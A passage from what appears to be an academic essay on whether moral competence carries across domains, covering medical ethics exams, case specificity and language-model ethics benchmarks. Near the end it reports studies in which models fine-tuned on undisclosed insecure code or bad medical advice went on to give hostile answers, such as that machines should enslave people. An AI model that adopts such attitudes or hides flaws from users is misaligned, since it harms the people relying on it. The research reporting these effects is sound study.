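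The group then tested 88 final-year students from all five medical schools in Ontario. *Performance-based assessment of clinical ethics using an objective structured clinical examination* (1996) reports an average correlation of 0.07 between the four stations and a reliability of 0.28 for the whole test. If scores follow a bell curve, a student who did better than average at one station had about a 52 per cent chance of doing so at another. The researchers calculated that a reliability of 0.80 would require 41 stations, or almost seven hours of testing. They concluded that the format could not be used on its own to decide who passes, but that it had promise for giving students feedback.

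The figure of 41 follows from the reliability of 0.28, which means that stable differences between students produce 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39, times as much variation in scores as error does. For a reliability of 0.80, they must produce four times as much. This ratio grows in proportion to the number of stations, so the test would have to be about ten times as long. By the same calculation, the six-station test would have needed only about 28 stations to reach 0.80. Both estimates come from fewer than a hundred volunteers, so neither is precise.

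Clinical examinations of this sort are often unreliable even when they don't test ethics. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011) combined 39 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* and found an average reliability across stations of 0.66. Tests with more stations tended to be more reliable, so the ethics tests may have been less reliable partly because they were short.

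The correlation of 0.07 does not show that moral competence is domain-specific, because all four stations in that test involved the same kind of decision, whether to forgo life-sustaining treatment. If two stations had been about dying patients and two about feral goats, many readers would have taken the same average correlation as evidence that medicine and conservation need different skills, even though the actual test found a correlation just as weak when every station was about dying patients.

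A study of domain specificity therefore has to compare the correlation between domains with the correlation within each. Suppose, with invented figures again, that people's scores on a hospital test and a conservation test correlate at 0.30. If two versions of either test correlate at only 0.46, psychologists would divide 0.30 by 0.46 and estimate the correlation between the underlying abilities at 0.65. If two versions correlate at 0.93, the estimate is only 0.32, and the two domains do seem to draw on different abilities. This correction works poorly for tests as unreliable as the four-station one, because dividing by a small number also magnifies any chance error in the correlation.

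### Case specificity

Researchers on medical diagnosis met the same puzzle twenty years earlier. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein's group at Michigan State University and another at McMaster University in Ontario watched doctors and students examine simulated patients, hoping to find the general skill that makes a good diagnostician. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports that everyone, from students to experienced doctors, thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathered information to test them. Experts differed only in making better first guesses. Success on one problem also poorly predicted success on the next, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

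Elstein called this "content specificity", which suggests that doctors do well on the diseases they know about. Later writers mostly say "case specificity", which describes the pattern without explaining it. In 2003 Kevin Eva linked the pattern to a wider finding in psychology that people's behaviour varies with their circumstances.

Early evidence counted against the explanation from knowledge. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving*, gave residents the same cases twice, with a different actor playing the patient each time. The residents knew just as much about the disease both times, but getting the diagnosis right with one actor hardly predicted getting it right with the other. Agreement was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

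Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, found something similar in written examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada. Each examination had about 35 cases, with one or more questions on each. About 80 per cent of the error variance came from differences between questions on the same case. A student could ask for the right test and then choose the wrong treatment. If students had failed cases because they didn't know the disease, they should have tended to get all the questions on a case right or all of them wrong. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study, also found that the cases themselves contributed at most about 2 per cent of the variance.

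Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, suspect that much of case specificity is ordinary measurement error. Measuring someone's thumb ten times with a ruler gives nearly the same length each time, but measuring a student's clinical skill at ten stations gives quite different results, partly because "clinical skill" is vague and checklists capture it roughly. They object that psychologists have treated this error as a discovery about how doctors think.

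Their objection applies at least as strongly to ethics, where the checklists are harder to write. But calling the remainder "error" doesn't show that it is all noise. R includes real skill at particular cases as well as tiredness, luck and bad marking, and a single sitting can't separate them. To separate them, researchers would have to give people the same cases again some weeks later, with new names and new actors. If the nurse spots the silent patient both times and misses the pressured one both times, she has a stable gap, but if she spots each of them once, either the test or her own performance is inconsistent.

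There is also evidence that a general ability contributes to performance across domains. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, compared statistical models of the grades that medical students received in different clinical placements. A model that combined a general ability with a separate ability for each placement explained the grades well, but neither kind of ability did so alone. Mattick and colleagues (2008) estimated that transferable skills accounted for 13 to 16 per cent of the variance in another clinical examination, and content-specific skills for 43 to 54 per cent. These figures are for diagnosis and clinical technique, so they can't be used in the formula for ethics. They do show that researchers can estimate both the general and specific parts, given enough people and enough kinds of case.

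Test designers have mostly responded by using many short cases instead of a few long ones. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to one written format, reports that an hour-long test with 20 cases and 60 questions reaches a reliability above 0.75. This approach is sound whatever causes case specificity. It makes a test better at measuring clinical reasoning in the field the cases come from, but it does not change D.

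### Ranking people and certifying them

The coefficients so far describe how well people's ranking in one domain predicts their ranking in another. If hospital scores predict how ten applicants will rank on conservation cases, they can help an agency choose the best adviser. But if the agency already has an adviser and needs to know whether she is good enough, her rank may be no help.

Suppose a hundred nurses take a hospital test and a conservation test, each with a pass mark of 60, and every nurse scores exactly 40 points lower on the conservation test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but even the best nurse, who scores 95 on the hospital test, fails the conservation test with 55.

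Scores on two tests can also be uncorrelated even when everyone who passes one passes the other. If all hundred nurses score between 80 and 90 on both the hospital test and the conservation test, but in a completely different order, the correlation may be zero even though they all passed both. It is low only because their scores hardly differ. Step 6 would be too strict if it told the agency to ignore a record like that.

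Brennan uses a separate coefficient, the index of dependability, for deciding whether a candidate has reached a set level. It includes differences in difficulty between tasks as error, because a candidate who happens to get easy tasks may pass when she shouldn't. In the Californian test, with five stations and three markers, the coefficient for ranking was 0.73 and the index was 0.70, which are close because the stations were about equally hard. There is no reason to expect cases about transfusions and cases about goats to be equally hard, especially for people who have dealt with only one of them.

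An examiner also needs more evidence to certify someone whose score is near the pass mark. The Californian scale ran from 0 to 4. With a pass mark of 2 and eight tasks per student, Brennan calculates that an examiner who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of each decision could pass only students who scored at least 2.6 and fail only those who scored 1.4 or less. Students in between would need to complete more tasks.

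An average over several domains can hide a very low score in one of them. A candidate who scores 95 in four domains and 20 in the fifth averages 80, which looks good even if her job will depend on the fifth. Something similar happens in medicine. *Medical licensing assessment will fall short of determining whether a UK medical graduate behaves* (2024) notes that some British medical schools let students who fail the ethics assessment pass their degree. A school that cares about ethics for its own sake would set a minimum score for it, and an agency that cares about a particular domain, such as conservation, would set a minimum for that domain.

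### What would support a wider conclusion

At least three kinds of evidence could justify using a hospital score as a guide to something else.

- The test could sample several domains. Five domains with four cases each would support a conclusion about a sixth of a similar kind. The weak point is the sampling, since nobody draws domains out of a hat. Test writers choose domains for which they can find cases and markers, so they are likely to pick well-studied fields such as medicine, and the sixth domain may be unlike all five.
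- Researchers could show that scores correlate. If several hundred people judge both hospital and conservation cases, and their scores agree well after allowing for noise, then a hospital score is evidence about conservation. But if they all studied both subjects at school, the correlation will mislead an agency that hires someone who learned only one.
- Researchers could identify a common mechanism, an ability that people demonstrably use in both domains. An optician tests your eyes on a chart of letters, and nobody asks for a correlation between reading charts and reading road signs, because we know why the two go together.

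Knowledge of a mechanism has to be quite detailed to help predict performance. Elstein's group found a method of diagnosis that doctors use on every kind of patient, but this didn't help predict who would diagnose well, because good and bad diagnosticians all used it. People might similarly follow the same steps when they judge the ethics of a blood transfusion and of an animal cull, but how well they carry out each step might still vary by person and domain.

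When two domains rely on a shared mechanism, failure in one can predict failure in the other more easily than success predicts success. If the nurse ignores inconvenient evidence on the ward, she will probably ignore it on the island too, and her judgment will suffer in both places. If she doesn't ignore it, she has one thing she needs on the island but may lack others. A failure on hospital cases can therefore help predict how she will do in other domains, but only if someone finds out why she failed. A candidate who fails because she doesn't know what a feeding tube does may still judge the case of the goats well.

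### Who decides the right answers

All these calculations use scores that depend on someone deciding what earns a point. To decide this for their first two stations, Singer and colleagues used videotapes of eight senior doctors at the Toronto Hospital dealing with the same simulated patients. Eight doctors from one hospital are probably enough for those stations, because hardly anyone thinks a doctor should write an order not to resuscitate a competent woman without speaking to her.

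Other cases divide reasonable people. *Professionalism and Ethics* describes a test for trainee paediatricians with four situations, all based on real cases, that have no correct answer. Examiners judge whether the trainees discuss them in line with particular ethical principles. All seven examiners who tried it strongly agreed that it improved their ability to assess trainees, but their approval doesn't show that the test identifies the trainees with better judgment.

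Script concordance tests handle disagreement among experts by scoring each answer according to how many panel members chose it. This is reasonable for diagnosis, where patients eventually get better or worse and panel members have had some chance to learn from the outcomes. In ethics, this method rewards agreement with the panel, even when the panel is wrong. A panel of plantation owners in 1840 could have given very consistent answers in defense of slavery. Lind's test avoids this problem by not scoring verdicts, so it can't show whether someone judges well.

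The choice of panel can make moral competence look domain-specific when it isn't. Suppose hospital ethicists write the answers for the hospital cases and wildlife managers write those for the conservation cases. The ethicists give great weight to individual suffering, while the managers give it little weight compared with the survival of a species. A candidate who cares a great deal about suffering will do well on the first test and badly on the second, even if she reasons the same way on both. The formula counts this gap as D, although it comes from the difference between the panels. If a single panel of utilitarians wrote all the answers, utilitarian candidates would do well in both domains, and their advantage over other candidates would appear as G.

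If markers gave credit for noticing and weighing what matters, whatever the verdict, Regan and Callicott could both score well on the case of the goats. But they would disagree about what deserves credit. Callicott would take marks off an answer that never asks whether the species matters for its own sake, while Regan might think that question only distracts from the goats.

Marking every answer by both standards and reporting both results would be more honest. If the nurse does well by both, the agency has some reason to trust her whichever standard is right. A good score by Callicott's standard alone mainly shows that she agrees with Callicott.

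## Language models: tests and training across domains

Suppose the conservation agency asks a language model its question about the goats. The model learned to write by predicting enormous amounts of text, which probably included textbooks on medical and environmental ethics, Callicott's replies to his critics, and reports from agencies that have shot goats on other islands. Unlike the nurse's career, its training covered more than one domain.

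According to step 3, having what competence requires in one domain doesn't always bring what it requires in another. This could be true of models but make little difference if training supplies what both domains require. Success in one domain would then predict success in the other, and the middle thesis would be false of models even if no skill carried over. This is the best reason to think the argument applies less to models than to people.

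But the training text is uneven, since people have presumably written far more about refusing medical treatment than about feral goats. In most of the cases it covers, an author has also already picked out the important facts. The tax lawyer accepted every principle he needed and still overlooked the daughter. A model could likewise summarise the dispute between Regan and Callicott on request, yet leave the plant's rarity out of a memo on goat control if nobody had asked about the dispute.

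Shared training text also affects what a study can detect. Nurses are strong in different domains because their careers differed, but models learn from much the same text and may all be weak in the same domain. Hospital scores could then rank the models correctly for the agency even if none was good enough to use.

But models are much easier to test than people. A reliable version of the Ontario ethics stations would have taken each student almost seven hours, whereas a model can answer forty cases from each of twenty domains in an afternoon without fatigue. Step 5 therefore describes how people usually build tests for models, but they don't have to accept that limit. Testing is limited instead by the supply of good cases and of people who can mark the answers.

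### Imitation, context and pluralism

In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing models. The first, according to the UAB Reporter, is that models have already encountered the moral questions that experts devised for people, along with commentary on the answers. The researchers therefore want new questions that make it hard to guess which answer the examiner wants, such as one about a complicated case of artificial insemination.

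A language model with no moral competence could appear to have domain-specific competence if it only repeated what people usually write about similar cases. It would do well on transfusions, which people have discussed for decades, and badly on the goats. This gap would look like the nurse's, but it would arise because the model had too little text to copy.

The second obstacle is that a moral judgment should respond to many features of a situation and ignore many others, but models also respond to features of the question itself. The researchers cite work in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short written reply. A comparison between medicine and conservation therefore needs the same format for both, because a difference in format could itself produce a gap in the results.

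Pluralism is the third obstacle. Haas and colleagues say that morality can "vary substantially across domains and cultures", and they suggest a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. Variation between domains seems easier to deal with, because fields such as medicine and conservation mostly raise different questions, and a test can include both. People from two cultures may give conflicting answers to the same question, and a test writer then has to decide whether both answers are acceptable.

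According to Snoswell and colleagues, existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. That is a reasonable start for the transfusion case, where most people in the field agree. It works less well for the island case, because the judgments of people who have never thought about whether a species matters apart from its members are a weak standard.

### New cases with irrelevant detail

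Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models from 2024 and early 2025, which companies had replaced several times by October 2026. In the first, the models answered twelve cases that other researchers had published, including the one about Heinz and the drug. Twenty-two lay people answered three cases each, and the researchers kept the best lay answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of five tasks, such as identifying the morally important features and weighing them.

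The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one case, Ethan inspects a couple's home for a cat rescue. Their three children are thin, wear clothes with holes and try to hug him, but the text never states that they may be neglected. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The irrelevant details include recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height.

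The table converts the ratings for the first task, identifying important features, into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to a layperson's. It gives a figure only where the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
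| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the lay people at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing features. No model differed clearly from the lay people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at saying what further information it would need. Like the tax lawyer, the models reasoned acceptably from the features they had listed but sometimes listed the wrong ones.

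The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay people at any task. This agrees with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, but the assessors were lay people and may not have recognised a better answer. They also agreed only modestly with each other. On average, about 73 per cent of those who judged a pair of answers chose the same one, compared with the roughly 62 per cent expected if around ten people chose at random.

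The cause of the models' decline is unclear because the new cases were unfamiliar, used plainer language and contained distracting details, any of which could have hurt performance. GPT-4o also rewrote the new cases for the researchers, which may have helped it answer them.

The two experiments differ in the format of their cases, not in their domain. Most of the 24 cases are about dealings between individuals, which Kilov and colleagues chose deliberately because they had in mind models that advise people on everyday problems. Both sets do mix settings a little. In the first, a doctor in a war has enough medicine for only one of two patients. In the second, two cases concern relatives on life support, and in another a man's grandmother serves him octopus a week after he has read how intelligent octopuses are. But the researchers pooled all twelve cases in each set when they rated the models,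 so the ratings don't show whether a model that did well on the medical cases also did well on the octopus case, and one such case would be too few to tell anyway.

### A thousand cases in four social settings

Kilov and several of his co-authors returned to the subject in July 2026 with a much larger test and newer models, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They accept much of steps 5 and 6, and argue that earlier datasets cover too few kinds of case to reveal anything about moral competence in general. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 cases, about 250 in each of four social domains: personal relationships, professional life, society and its institutions, and outsiders to one's group. Within each domain, the cases cover fifty combinations of concerns from moral foundations theory, such as care with loyalty.

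In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to read a letter from its eldest member and share out the care of elderly relatives. Anika wants to hire an agency instead, because the ritual puts pressure on the same women every year. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features, then asked again after adding irrelevant text. Some versions mentioned a ticking clock and creaking chairs in the Patels' living room. Others began with an unrelated conversation or a short story about a drunk at a railway station.

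The study tested eight models released between February and April 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Nemotron 3 Super. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the lists were with and without noise, with 1 meaning identical. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases averaged 0.61, so the lists produced with noise still related to the case. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to 0.61 in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect a failure.

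The noise often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models divided the same content differently, though they admit their measure may be too coarse to show a real change.

That worry is serious because someone can misjudge a case by missing a single fact. Suppose a model lists ten features of the gangrene case, including the daughter's habit of answering for her father, but omits the daughter once noise appears. If the other nine features match at 0.86 and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.61, the average falls only to about 0.84, so the model would pass comfortably despite making the tax lawyer's mistake.

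Stability also doesn't show that the first list was right. If the nurse forgets the plant both when she reads a clean description of the island and when someone adds the weather, her answers are stable. Kilov and colleagues say that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. They assume, based on earlier studies, that models do well on clean cases, but those studies, including their own, used older models and mostly interpersonal cases. The assumption is therefore weakest for unfamiliar domains, where testing it would be most useful.

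Stable lists also don't show whether models weigh the features consistently. MORPH-1K takes the stories it uses as noise from Shaw and colleagues (2026). Zhu and Lazar report that in that earlier study the stories shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Both results could be correct, since a model might list Anika's unpaid work each time but give it less weight after reading about the drunk.

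The paper reports results for each model and each kind of noise, but not for each social domain. Separate results would be interesting, although the four domains differ from those of the thesis. The "professional" domain combines the ward, the law office and the building site. Environmental concern appears mainly as one theme under purity, alongside cleanliness and health, and a plant's rarity doesn't fit easily under any of the five foundations. The agency would therefore learn little about the goats even from consistent results across all four domains.

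### Whether mathematics predicts moral reasoning

If moral competence were only general reasoning skill, the models that are best at mathematics should also be best at ethics. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in *MoReBench*, using 1,000 dilemmas on 16 topics, including healthcare, education and business. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the marking schemes, one per dilemma. Each scheme had at least 20 criteria and was reviewed by a second expert. For a plan to use AI for mental health care, one criterion might be that the answer considers the patients.

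This approach avoids rewarding only one verdict. To check this, experts wrote careful answers to thirty dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful answers for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of answers scored 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference.

The researchers then scored 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, on the reasoning they display before answering. They compared the scores with four other measures, covering mathematics, programming, difficult academic questions and users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically (the paper's text gives slightly lower averages than its table).

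This supports step 1 less strongly than it appears to, partly because the study covered only 14 models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study could have missed quite a strong link.

The other problem is that companies don't all display the same amount of a model's reasoning. Users can see the full reasoning of open models such as Qwen3, but usually only a summary for closed models. The two Qwen3 models met about 69 per cent of the criteria on identifying relevant considerations, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may have scored lower because Google's summary left things out, in which case its score partly measures how much Google chose to publish. The length of the reasoning also affects scores. In most families of models, the largest model scored best only after the researchers adjusted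 for length.

In a smaller part of the study, which bears on the breadth of training, the researchers told models to reason within a particular ethical theory. The models averaged 66 per cent on Kant's ethics and 65 on utilitarianism, but 58 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 on a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two theories may be more prominent in the academic literature, or that the methods companies use to train models favour them. If the literature is the reason, models are better at what people have written more about, and one would expect the same pattern in moral questions about transfusions and goats. But this part of the study compared theories, not domains, so the evidence is only suggestive.

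### The dispute over the marking

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that MoReBench had underrated the models, because an answer to a dilemma has to follow some line of thought and so will leave out considerations its author knows about. They therefore had newer models write a marking scheme, as the human experts had done.

On 100 dilemmas, the marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts' schemes contained. Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, but their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 54 to 58 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. The gap between the small models' schemes and their answers also shows that knowing a consideration is different from using it, as it was for the tax lawyer. A request for a marking scheme invites the model to list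 everything that could matter, while people who ask for advice seldom request such a list.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared only in the models' schemes or only in the experts'. Across eleven models, they found 5,748 points only in the models' schemes and 2,542 only in the experts'. The models' surplus came mostly from points that apply to any subject, such as presenting both sides fairly, separating facts from assumptions and connecting the reasons to the conclusion. The experts more often added particular consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution. The counts were almost equal for duties that go with a role, such as a doctor's or a teacher's.

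| Kind of point | Only in experts' schemes | Only in models' schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Duties that go with a role | 176 | 173 |
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |

This is the study's closest evidence on the distinction between the general and specific parts of competence, and it suggests that models are especially strong in the general part. But GPT-5.4 helped to produce the counts, a smaller OpenAI model sorted the counted items by kind, and the comparison covers the hundred dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most to add. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that advice about how to present an argument may not be a moral consideration at all.

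Under MoReBench's instructions, the experts' criteria were supposed to reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 5,043 of the 11,450 public criteria as too specific and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of this correction was probably fair, because an answer that makes one point well fails a criterion that requires two. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, and in ethics the specific point can be the important one. The lawyer could have met "considers whether the patient's choice is free" by saying that the patient had signed the form. That answer would not have met the more specific "notices that the daughter answered every question". Another problem is that two of the models being tested revised the criteria.

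The models scored almost the same on the revised test. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Perhaps both are good enough at this kind of structured analysis to do well on the test, but scores this close are little help in judging whether skill in one domain goes with skill in another.

The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been near the bottom on displayed reasoning, but it came first when Zhu and Lazar scored open-ended answers, under both the old and new criteria. MoReBench's finding about mathematics may therefore depend on which text is scored. Settling this would require recalculating the correlations from complete answers and with more models.

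Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell whether a score of 60 per cent is good or bad without human scores on the same task. The thirty dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues used as a check offer a rough comparison, since experts who tried to write excellent answers of about 500 words scored only a little above 0.5 out of 1. A model that scores below 1 therefore isn't necessarily worse than a person.

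MoReBench could also help test step 6. Its 500 public dilemmas cover 16 topics, an average of about thirty per topic. Researchers could check whether the models that do best on healthcare also do best on business, and whether all models do worse on some topics. Libert and colleagues found little such agreement between their three simulated jobs, but they had only one scenario per job. Thirty dilemmas per topic would be a much better test, provided the criteria for different topics are equally strict.

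### Medical principles and farm animals

Some tests examine a single field in more depth. PrinciplismQA, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models on medical ethics using the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress. Models knew the principles better than they applied them. They had particular trouble with dilemmas about beneficence, where they tended to give other principles too much weight. This would matter if, for example, an eight-year-old refused a transfusion. Further training on medical material could improve a model's results, which would fit the view that competence in medical ethics is partly specific to medicine, but the training might simply have taught the models more medicine.

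ChatGPT sorted arguments less well in Lind's doctor dilemma than in his workers dilemma, but the versions tested are now years out of date.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues found that models could recognise statements that discount animals because of their species, but often judged those statements morally acceptable. When writing freely, models frequently excused harm to farmed animals but refused to excuse harm to other animals. Singer would call this inconsistent. One would also expect it from a system that imitates people, most of whom treat farmed animals and pets differently.

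Whether this is a failure of competence depends on who is right about the moral status of pigs. Even a model that met Singer's standard might handle the island case badly, because someone can care about every animal and still overlook the plant.

These tests use different questions and standards, so a model's score on one can't be compared with its score on another. A useful comparison would keep the model, format and graders the same and change only the domain.

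### When training in one domain changes others

Research on training provides the strongest evidence that moral behaviour can carry over from one domain to another in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that machines should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

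The researchers then repeated the training, but this time the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the assistant was deceiving nobody. The broad misbehaviour did not appear. Because the flaws in the code were the same, the original training seems to have taught the model something about the assistant's attitude to the user, which it then applied beyond coding.

Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced a similar effect by training models on bad medical advice. The models then gave harmful answers on subjects far removed from medicine up to 40 per cent of the time. This transfer out of the medical domain counts against the strong thesis as applied to conduct.

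The spread of bad conduct across domains after training is much weaker evidence about competence than about behavior. A model that reliably gives dangerous advice may know what good advice would be, just as a con man may understand honesty. Training had changed what the models did, but nobody had shown that it changed what they could judge. The spread of bad conduct also doesn't show that good judgment would spread in the same way. One harmful attitude can spoil answers in every domain, but good judgment takes knowledge of what to look for as well as a good attitude.

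Some work on good conduct points in the same direction. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked whether a model needs a long list of rules or can learn from a single general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. Large models trained on the single principle became broadly harmless and stopped expressing a wish for power, though the principle didn't mention power. But more detailed rules gave better control over particular kinds of harm. This is roughly what one would expect from steps 1 to 3, since a general concern carries over a long way but part of what a judge needs remains specific.

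Avoiding harm is easier than judging a hard case, though. A model can avoid saying anything terrible about the goats by recommending further consultation, but that wouldn't help the agency decide what to do.

Language models also allow a test of step 3 that would be hard to run on people. Researchers could remove writing about environmental ethics from a model's training text but leave the ecology in. They could then train one copy of the model to identify and weigh what matters in hospital cases, train another on the same amount of statistics, and give both copies conservation cases without hints. If the first copy judged those cases better, some moral skill would have carried over from medicine. The filter would have to be thorough, because a model trained on even a few good essays about feral goats might just be reproducing their arguments.
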